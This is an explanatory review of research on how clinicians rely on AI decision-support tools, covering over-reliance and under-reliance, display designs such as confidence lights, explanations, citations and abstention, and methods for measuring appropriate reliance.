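The doctors failed at almost the same rate in both situations, about 36% and 35%. But CORA was right far more often than it was wrong, so rejecting right advice lowered their accuracy more. Adopting all the right advice would have raised their accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while resisting all the wrong advice would have added about 2. These counts also imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting every answer. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from reconsidering alone.

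As with the accuracy condition, the balance would shift if the 17 errors were more dangerous than the 61, or if the AI were less accurate.

Other studies suggest that specialists in particular tend to hold on to their own views. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but relied little on AI overall. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported in August 2026 that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. People also underuse advice from other people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found people typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate when they revise their own.

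Under-reliance is easy to overlook because it leaves patients with the care they would have had without the tool. If a doctor misses a clot that the AI flagged, people may not think to ask why the flag made no difference. Jackson and colleagues cite studies of tools in real care in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgment, and patient outcomes did not change.

### Trust after an error

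In some of the studies Strong and colleagues reviewed, trust collapsed after a single error. Even a good tool can lose trust this way, because it will eventually make a mistake. A radiologist who stops using a 95% accurate tool after one error loses far more correct advice than incorrect advice.

The study by Choudhury and colleagues used two sets of cases, each beginning with four right recommendations. In one set, average trust rose to 5.38 out of 7 by the fourth case and fell to 3.56 at the fifth, where the AI was wrong for the first time. Participants gave this rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so the fall shows that they found the advice less convincing, not that their trust collapsed in response to a known error. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the wrong recommendation.

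Afterwards, trust tended to decline over the remaining cases in one set but not in the other. By the 17th case, participants had seen many errors, yet 53 of the 68 still accepted a correct recommendation. This may be because they received feedback every time, so they learned about the AI's successes as well as its failures. Clinicians on a ward, by contrast, may hear about a dramatic failure and never learn how often the tool was right.

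Choudhury and colleagues also cite automation experiments in which people reacted especially strongly to failures and trust was hard to rebuild after a system had performed badly. It is unclear how well this applies to clinicians. Only one of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance.

Clinicians also bring attitudes from earlier technology to AI. When researchers were planning the mammogram experiment reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), a senior radiologist told them that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust AI as a result. Such distrust was reasonable for the old software but may be too strong for a much better successor.

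In the nurse study, people who said they wanted to use AI in their practice trusted its recommendations more, while general trust in AI made no clear difference. An enthusiast will therefore probably accept more of a tool's advice than a sceptic in the same department, but will not necessarily make better decisions. None of the studies in Jackson's review tested whether prior attitudes affected performance.

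### When overriding is right

How often clinicians should override a tool depends partly on whether it suits their patients. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial product on 336 X-ray images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. Repeated fractures can give these children's bones an unusual shape, and the developer had not trained the tool specifically on such patients. The tool classified 74.8% of examinations correctly, compared with about 90% in an earlier study of adults. Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging averaged 83.4% without it.

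At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and marked one that was not there in the other 24. A high override rate for this tool in these patients could be a sign of good judgment.

The figure of 76 out of 86 compares the AI with readings the radiologists made before they saw its output, so it does not count overrides. A majority of seven specialists is also likely to be right more often than any one of them. A single radiologist who disagrees with the tool should therefore be less confident than 76 out of 86 would suggest.

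At least eight weeks later, the radiologists read the images again with the AI's marks, and their average accuracy rose to 90.7%. The AI was less accurate than the radiologists but still helped them, mainly by reducing false alarms. But each radiologist also withdrew, on average, about 35 suspected fractures in agreement with the AI, and 16 of those were real. When they added a fracture that the AI had marked, they were right 89% of the time.

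The AI's marks were therefore much better evidence than the absence of a mark. The radiologists found 80% of the fractures on the first reading, without the AI, and 77% with it, although their overall accuracy improved. No group read the images twice without the AI, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. Still, this pattern is expected when a tool misses many real fractures. A department using it could reasonably tell its radiologists to examine every mark, but not to withdraw a finding just because the tool had not marked it.

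### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers often explain over-reliance by anchoring, the tendency for an initial piece of information to pull a later judgment too far towards it. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers modelled the second estimate as a weighted combination:

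Estimate with AI = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The AI clearly influenced the experts, but this does not show that they relied on it too much. If two independent estimates are equally accurate, it is sensible to give each about half the weight. A better test of anchoring would vary whether clinicians see the advice before or after forming their own view. Jackson and colleagues found one such study, in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice first. We would not expect this result if anchoring were harming their judgment.

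The pathology experiment did find harm. A tissue sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it put the sample on the wrong side of that threshold. Wrong AI advice led experts to overturn 38 correct judgments, while right advice led them to correct only 29 wrong ones. The AI therefore made judgments about whether a sample could be sequenced slightly worse, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

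Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 overturned judgments divided by all 560 AI-assisted estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher when the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 may reflect ordinary variation between one reading and the next.

The experiment also tested time pressure by giving the experts a 10-second countdown on half of the images. The weight they put on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, but they overturned a correct judgment 19 times in each condition. Those mistakes missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, though with so few cases the difference could be chance. Relying more on AI under time pressure is not necessarily bad. In another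 study, reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, a time limit made unaided clinicians less accurate, and AI advice restored their accuracy.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent text is a plausible reason that clinicians accept wrong advice, but researchers have not tested this directly. Language models' text sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, and NEJM Clinician calls the resulting danger a "fluency trap". Researchers could test the effect by comparing how clinicians respond to the same wrong diagnosis in polished prose and as a bare label. The Pakistani trial did not make this comparison, so its results cannot show whether the writing or the diagnosis itself misled the doctors.

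The closest evidence comes from how doctors judged CORA's citations. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was initially right, doctors who thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in 8 of 23. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so doctors who were already inclined to believe CORA's answer may have judged its citations more generously.

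Diffused responsibility, in which each party to a shared decision may rely on another to catch mistakes, is also only a proposed explanation. For example, a doctor may assume the developer tested the tool, while the developer assumes the doctor will check its output. The registry entry for the Pakistani trial lists this among the possible causes, along with fatigue and financial incentives to work quickly, but the trial did not vary any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which fits the explanation but does not establish it. Researchers could test it by telling half of the clinicians in a study that they would have to justify each decision to a colleague, then checking whether that group caught more errors without also rejecting more right advice.

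## Presenting the output so that it can be checked

Neither experience nor 20 hours of training fully protects doctors against wrong advice, so developers have tried changing how the tool presents its advice. They can choose when the advice appears and whether it comes with a confidence rating, an explanation or links to sources. They can also have the tool withhold advice when its confidence is low. Most of these designs aim to reduce over-reliance, but any of them can also lead clinicians to reject correct advice or spend longer on each case.

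How well clinicians can review AI advice depends largely on how hard it is to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from manipulation, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. A doctor can confirm in seconds that a patient's kidney function is poor, but not that a model has combined 40 measurements correctly.

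### Making the clinician answer first

Software can withhold its advice until the clinician has entered an answer, mainly so that the advice doesn't anchor the clinician's judgment. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes users think before accepting advice. In one-off decisions, according to *AI Watchdog*, forcing designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three such designs failed in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking.

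*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, describes earlier work in which stricter forcing designs improved decisions but users found them harder to use.

The trial by Everett and colleagues gives an idea of how much longer doctors take when they answer before seeing the AI's opinion. Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case on average, against 631 for those who saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. However, six of the 43 doctors in the answer-first group did not always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the case without their own answer. Without those six, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than in the AI-first group. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, but these doctors had volunteered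 for a study of AI.

The extra time did not produce better decisions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the study is a poor test of whether a design protects against wrong advice, because the AI was more accurate than the doctors and the researchers planted no errors. Under those conditions, any design that leads doctors to follow the AI more will tend to raise their scores.

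In the trial, doctors in the answer-first group pasted their own answers in along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions not to. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of answer-first cases but only 3% of AI-first cases. Copied diagnoses are of little use as a second opinion, and developers can avoid this copying by giving the model only the case at first and showing it the doctor's answer afterwards.

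When clinicians answer before seeing the AI's output, the output can also reassure them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms before and after seeing AI output. They changed the grade in 9.7% of readings but their confidence in 19.2%, and confidence rose much more often than it fell. Some of these changes may have come from reading the images twice, since no group reread them without AI.

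A sleep study suggests that the effect of explaining AI advice depends on when the advice is given. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professionals to mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. When they used the AI to check their finished work, their median performance on individual events was about 30% better with explanations than without. Checking afterwards took longer than having help from the start, which most of the eight preferred. The researchers scored the results against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so the scoring favours people who follow the AI's advice.

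An answer-first design is therefore easiest to justify for decisions that are serious but not urgent. It would be a poor choice for an alert that a patient is deteriorating.

### Warning that the advice may be wrong

A confidence display should help clinicians save their effort for doubtful advice. Qazi's group tested one in a trial posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the group's first trial, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases.

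One group in the trial saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light. The percentage was the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. The trial's registry entry names the three as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the last of which is the model behind ChatGPT-5.1, the source of the advice.

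The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain was about 15 points on each. That would be a large gain for such a simple change, but the confidence interval is also consistent with a very small one. The trial tested both cues together, so the benefit may have come from the traffic light, the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, or both.

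The average also does not show what happened when the warning itself was wrong. A red light on correct advice could lead a doctor to reject it, and a green or orange light on wrong advice could make the error more convincing. The researchers planned to compare the effects of the different colours, which would help to show whether this happened.

Wrong warnings are likely to be a bigger problem in practice than in the trial, where half of the advice contained errors. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. Among 1,000 recommendations:

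| | Half of the advice is wrong | One in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong advice | 400 | 80 |
| Red lights on right advice | 100 | 180 |
| Share of red lights that are mistaken | 20% | 69% |
| Share of advice without a red light that is wrong | 20% | 2.7% |

If the AI were more accurate, most red lights would appear on correct advice, and doctors might learn to ignore them, as they did with drug alerts. The few remaining errors would also be harder to catch, because doctors would have good reason to check less carefully when the light was not red.

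The trial may have made the light look more accurate than it would be on a ward, because GPT-5.1 was rating advice that people had deliberately altered. It may well rate its own mistaken answers highly, and models trained on similar text may agree with it. A hospital considering such a light should first measure how often it turns red for the AI's own errors.

There is less evidence for other confidence displays. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spine scans. When they could also see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are good if the physicians skipped only areas that needed no attention, but trust ratings and review times don't measure this.

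The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has registered a trial of two more ways of presenting an AI's prediction for patients with chest pain or breathlessness. One uses the prediction to update the probability of disease, so clinicians would not have to do the calculation themselves. The other adds a 95% interval to the prediction.

### Explaining the answer

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can notice when an AI has reached its answer for a bad reason. The best-known test of this predates current models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart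 failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half also saw explanations in the form of heat maps, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

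| | No explanation | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The trial included cases without AI, so it measured the harm from bad advice directly. The heat maps reduced that harm by 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat or not at all. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with heat maps as evidence against explanations, but does not mention that accuracy fell further without them. It would be fairer to conclude that the heat maps fell far short of undoing the harm.

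One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A statement that the prediction depended mainly on age would have been easier to check.

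Later studies show that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin diagnosis, in which explanations, some written by language models, increased automation bias among lay people. Experienced primary care physicians were less likely to follow the wrong advice.

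In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combined different types of data, written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations improved decisions overall, but mainly by making people more willing to follow the AI. That can be useful when a tool is usually right, but people who call for explanations as a safeguard usually want them to help users catch wrong advice.

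Some evidence suggests that explanations help. Strong and colleagues describe a study in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, counting both the right advice they accepted and the wrong advice they rejected. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and higher trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. But many of those studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI help, which cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In one such study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that included explanations.

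More information also doesn't always increase trust. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat. Mean trust was 4.95 for the Centor Score (a checklist that doctors already know), 4.65 for an AI that displayed its performance figures, and 4.62 for one that displayed how each symptom contributed. All of the AI's recommendations were correct, so the lower trust did not reflect better judgment.

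### Showing the steps the AI took

Agentic AI systems can search guidelines, use calculators or examine part of an image while working on a case, and some show these steps to the user. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to review outputs for 315 cases that included medical images. The study compared OpenAI's o3 model with tools, the same model without tools, and the older GPT-4o.

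In one case, a young woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. When it could use tools, it found a guideline that warns against adenosine in asthma and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor could quickly check that correction against the patient's history and the guideline.

The physicians preferred the tool-using version's reasoning in 84% of cases. Citing literature or guidelines was the main reason in 119 of those 265 cases, and marking the relevant part of an image was the main reason in 69. When they rejected its reasoning, the most common problem was that it kept returning to the same points, so showing every step can make an answer harder to check.

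Yan and colleagues also had the physicians rank the three final answers by how willing they were to adopt each one. Ranking a wrong answer first counted as over-reliance, and ranking a right answer second or third counted as aversion.

| | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers ranked first) | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Aversion (share of right answers not ranked first) | 4.6% | 52.9% |

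The gap in aversion is less dramatic than it looks, because only one answer per case could come first. If both versions were right and the physician preferred the one with tools, the other counted as a case of aversion, even though the physician might have accepted either. A physician could also rank a wrong answer first because the other two were worse, without being willing to treat a patient based on it. The study measured which outputs physicians preferred, so its rates are not comparable with those from trials in which doctors accepted or rejected advice.

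The over-reliance figures still give some reason for caution. Even the version with tools was right in only 34.9% of these difficult cases, and physicians ranked about a quarter of its wrong answers first even though they could see its steps.

### Linking to sources

Sources can help doctors accept right advice and detect wrong advice. The study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that they help more with accepting right advice. When CORA was right and the doctor was initially wrong, doctors adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. But when CORA was wrong, doctors who had initially been right were also more likely to abandon their answer if they thought a citation supported CORA's.

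On average, citations were a useful sign of whether CORA was right. It was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors who rated the sources found that at least one supported the answer, and on 66% of the others. The danger is a source that covers the right topic but does not support the recommendation, such as a guideline that recommends the drug for adults when the patient is a child. Chanda and colleagues also cite research in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in an answer.

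The doctors in that study had to judge every source before giving a final answer, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences for them. People often skip the sources when they are free to. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 online workers checked factual claims with the evidence available in the same window, and rated the evidence the most useful information they had. They used it less when the AI also gave a written explanation, which suggests that a fluent summary can take the place of checking.

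A developer should put each source passage next to the claim it supports and show the passage's date and the patients it applies to. Chanda and colleagues propose testing designs that warn when the search found little, distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that is only about the same subject, and require a check before a doctor changes an answer.

### Staying silent when unsure

A tool can also withhold its advice when its confidence is low, which researchers call abstention. This should reduce over-reliance on the AI's weakest answers and save clinicians the work of assessing them. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* recommends that models pass highly ambiguous cases to an expert.

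Suppose an AI would be right in 900 of 1,000 cases if it answered them all, but it gives no answer in the 200 where it is least confident. If 140 of those answers would have been right and 60 wrong, then 760 of the 800 answers it does give, or 95%, are right. Clinicians no longer see 60 wrong answers, but they also lose 140 right ones, on cases that may be difficult for them too. Whether this helps depends on how well they do on those cases without the AI.

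With abstention, 95% of the remaining advice is right, so by the accuracy condition clinicians have to be more selective about overriding it. A clinician who keeps overriding as often as before may do more harm. The AI also made the 40 remaining errors with relatively high confidence.

Some clinicians may welcome abstention more than others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which studies financial advice, proposes that abstention reduces the mental burden on people who consider themselves experts, making them more willing to accept the advice they do get. It predicts no such benefit for people who feel less expert. A specialist might therefore appreciate a tool that sometimes abstains, while a trainee might only notice that it gave no help with the hard cases.

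A tool that abstains must show that it has done so rather than leave the screen blank. If a bleed detector shows no mark, the radiologist could think it found no bleeding when it was unsure or never received the scan. The display should give a different message for each of these three cases.

### A worked display for a sepsis score

A bare risk score is hard to check. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* that clinicians rejected such scores in early interviews because the scores did not show how the patient's illness had developed. The researchers built a display with a graph of risk over time, a recommendation written by a language model, and a list of the main risk factors, which users could open to see the underlying measurements. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians reported a lower mental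 workload and more confidence with it, but their accuracy did not measurably change, so the added confidence was not clearly an improvement.

Clinicians also want to know how far they can rely on a tool. The chest X-ray experts in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to know why a tool flagged a finding, how certain it was and where it was likely to fail. A doctor interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* asked for a tool's sensitivity and specificity and the standard its developers had compared it with.

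The following display shows invented figures for a hospital's sepsis score. In this example, the hospital has checked the percentages against its own patients.

| Item | What the screen shows | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 12% chance of sepsis in the next 12 hours, calculated at 14:10 | Misreading what the score predicts, or using an old one |
| Comparison | Average for this ward: 3% | Treating 12% as either negligible or near certain |
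| Trend | 4% at 06:00, 7% at 10:00, 12% at 14:10 | Missing a steady rise |
| Main inputs | Heart rate 118 at 14:05; temperature 38.4 °C at 14:00; white cell count 15.2, yesterday | Accepting a score based on a wrong or outdated value |
| Missing data | Lactate not measured | Assuming the score includes every relevant test |
| Local record | Last six months: 300 alerts, 45 with sepsis; 15 sepsis cases had no alert | Trusting an alert, or the absence of one, too much |
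| Known limits | Not tested on patients under 18 | Using the score on the wrong patient |
| If unavailable | "No score: no vital signs for six hours" | Mistaking silence for low risk |

The FDA also recommends showing the list of inputs. Doctors can use it to spot a wrong value and to see how much the score depends on signs that had already worried them, such as the fever and fast heartbeat.

In the local record, 85% of alerts were false and the score missed a quarter of sepsis cases. The record describes all alerts together, so the doctor should not use it to adjust the 12% a second time.

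The main screen should leave out decimal places, which suggest more precision than the score has. It should also leave out separate figures such as "AI confidence 94%", which are easy to confuse with the patient's risk, and the weights of dozens of variables, which nobody can check at the bedside. The developer's overall accuracy figures and the standard used to define sepsis can go on a linked page. The hospital should not use a traffic-light display until it has measured how often each colour is wrong.

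The display should also leave out a language model's explanation of why the patient probably has sepsis, which would make a 12% risk sound like a diagnosis and could draw attention away from the measurements. It should not include an instruction to start antibiotics, because the score estimates the chance of sepsis and not whether treatment would help this patient. The display could instead offer a link to order the missing lactate test, which would give the doctor evidence that the score did not include.

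## Measuring reliance before launch and in use

Even a carefully designed display can mislead clinicians, so a hospital has to test how its own clinicians respond to the tool. Before launch, it can give them past cases with known answers. Once the tool is in use, the hospital has to check real cases, where it may learn the right answer late or never.

### Deciding twice

In the usual test, clinicians record a decision on each case, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Each case needs a reliable answer, such as a biopsy result or the agreement of several experts who have not seen the AI's output. Correct and wrong advice should come in random order, because a run of correct advice at the start can win clinicians' trust. Some clinicians would change their minds on a second look even without the advice, so the hospital should withhold it on a random share of the cases and count how often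 they do so.

The most informative cases are those in which either the clinician or the AI is right at first, but not both. Two ratios summarise them:

Relative AI reliance = times the clinician switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the clinician was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = times the clinician kept their own right answer ÷ cases where the clinician was right and the AI was wrong

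A clinician who accepted all advice would score 100% on the first ratio and 0% on the second, and one who ignored the AI would score the reverse. Only a clinician who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

Suppose a hospital tests its clinicians on 200 cases.

| First answers | Cases | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 110 | 110 |
| Only the AI right | 40 | 12 |
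| Only the clinician right | 30 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 146 |

Relative AI reliance is 12 of 40, or 30%, and relative self-reliance is 24 of 30, or 80%. The clinicians corrected 12 of their mistakes and abandoned 6 right answers, a net gain of 6 cases that raised their accuracy from 70% to 73%. The AI alone was right in 150 cases, or 75%, so these clinicians would have done slightly better by accepting all of its advice.

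The same calculation works with percentages:

Change in accuracy = relative AI reliance × share of cases where only the AI is right − (1 − relative self-reliance) × share where only the clinician is right

Here that is 0.30 × 20% − 0.20 × 15%, or 3 points. This version is useful because testers often plant extra errors to get enough cases of wrong advice. If the clinician is right and the AI wrong in only 5% of cases on the ward, the same behaviour would raise accuracy by 5 points. But clinicians may check less carefully when errors are rare, so the ratios could also change.

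Only 70 of the 200 cases count towards the ratios, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 18% to 45% for relative AI reliance and from 63% to 90% for relative self-reliance. The real uncertainty is larger if ten clinicians each read the same 20 cases, because one unusually hard case could then lead all ten to make a mistake.

### A test with 223 dermatologists

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues ran this test online with 223 dermatologists, recruited mainly through the German professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw a simulated AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and set it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

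| First answers | Decisions | Good outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 1,384 | Switched to the right answer: 139 | 10% |
| Only the dermatologist right | 569 | Kept the right answer: 487 | 86% |

Accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.9%, although the AI was right 79% of the time. A dermatologist who never looked at the AI's rating would have scored 100% where these scored 86%, so the 86% doesn't necessarily show good judgment. On the same measures, the physicians who used CORA, which cites its sources, scored 64% and 65%.

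The scoring makes the dermatologists look less willing to follow the AI's advice than they were. Küper and colleagues counted a rating as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion, or 40 or below for a benign one. If a dermatologist first rated a melanoma at 30, then moved to 55 after seeing the AI's rating of 80, the change would be scored as a failure to follow correct advice. In a clinic, the higher rating might lead to a biopsy.

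A finer measure, the weight of advice, also shows little movement. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. In the melanoma example it is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. The dermatologists averaged about 0.1, or a tenth of the way to the advice.

The researchers also chose the AI's errors at random, regardless of the image's difficulty, whereas a real AI's errors may cluster on difficult images. A hospital should therefore include some of the tool's own past errors in its test rather than only invented ones.

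### A single score for reliance

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, propose a single score called Appropriate Reliance. It is the share of all cases in which one of these things happens:

- the clinician switches to the AI's right answer
- the clinician keeps a right answer against wrong advice
- both are wrong at first, but the clinician then finds the right answer
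- both are wrong and the clinician stays wrong, but becomes less confident
- both are right and the clinician becomes more confident

They applied it to six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images. The pooled score was 28%, which is "poor" on their scale (20% to 30%). A score below 20% is "insufficient", and one of 60% or more is "excellent".

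In five of the six experiments, clinicians kept a wrong answer more often than they switched to the AI's right one, although the difference was clear in only three. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse, their term for ignoring right advice, is more common and more harmful than misuse, or following wrong advice. The dermatology results suggest the same. Accuracy still improved with AI, by 3.5 points in Cabitza and colleagues' pooled analysis, though their abstract gives 2.

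Their conclusion about disuse is better supported than the score. In the 200-case example, the clinicians handled 36 of the disagreements well. If their confidence never changed, they would score 36 ÷ 200, or 18% ("insufficient"). If they became more confident in all 110 cases where they and the AI were both right, the score would be 73% ("excellent"), with every decision the same. Even clinicians who handled all 70 disagreements perfectly would score only 35% if their confidence didn't change.

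A clinician who is already completely confident about an easy case cannot become more confident, so the case lowers the score. The score also rises when a clinician loses confidence in a case that both the clinician and the AI got wrong. But on a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are the same answer, and the AI's agreement is normally a good reason to become more confident. A hospital would learn more from the two ratios, the number of cases behind each, and a separate measure of confidence.

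### Why trust surveys and override rates mislead

Trust surveys are cheaper than any of these tests, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that the surveys do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Their review of 22 studies found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so a hospital can't assume their figures apply to experienced doctors.

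The dermatology study shows why a rise in trust is hard to interpret. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its right answers and also more likely to abandon their own. Greater trust could therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the AI is right. Trust also explained only about 6% of the variation in how far dermatologists moved towards the advice. (The paper gives higher figures, 24% and 21%, for the two ratios, but its own test statistics imply about 6% and 4%.)

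Override rates at least measure behaviour, but they count good and bad overrides together. The three clinicians below each see the 200 cases from the earlier example and override the AI equally often.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice (of 40) | 28 | 22 | 40 |
| Rejected wrong advice (of 30) | 24 | 30 | 12 |
| Total overrides | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Change in accuracy | +3 points | +9 points | −9 points |

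A hospital that looked only at override rates could not tell the best of these clinicians from the worst. It could also lower the rate without improving any decision, for example by making doctors write a paragraph for every override. Some would then accept wrong advice to save time.

No clinician overrode anything in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025), which presents a fall in the override rate from 87.6% to 33.3% as a success. A language model wrote diagnoses from the old hospital records of 6,689 patients with heart and circulatory disease, and rated its own confidence and the clarity of its explanations. The researchers used a formula to combine the confidence rating with the length of the diagnosis and its similarity to the one in the patient's record, and counted an override when the result fell below a threshold.

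The rate fell after the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the formula and refined the model. They set out to reject wrong diagnoses without rejecting too many right ones, but the override rate itself does not show whether they succeeded. When the model rated its explanation as clear, the formula was:

Score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length score

A diagnosis with the maximum confidence (1), a suitable length (1) and the minimum similarity (0.1) would score 0.73. That is above the threshold of 0.55, so the formula would accept the diagnosis even though it barely resembled the one in the record. The formula also needs the recorded diagnosis as an input, which a doctor seeking advice on a new patient would not have. Yu and colleagues plan to compare their rates with those of real physicians, the test that could show whether clinicians trust the system more.

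### What reliance measures leave out

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a well-run reliance test can overlook much of what makes a tool useful. The position paper is by some of the researchers behind the sepsis study in which clinicians negotiated with the AI. They object to evaluations that measure only trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task.

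One of their objections is that clinicians often accept part of a recommendation, which a yes-or-no measure cannot record. Another is that the AI may have a different role in the test than on the ward. Advice that changes decisions in a study may be useless in a hospital if it appears after the doctor has entered the order.

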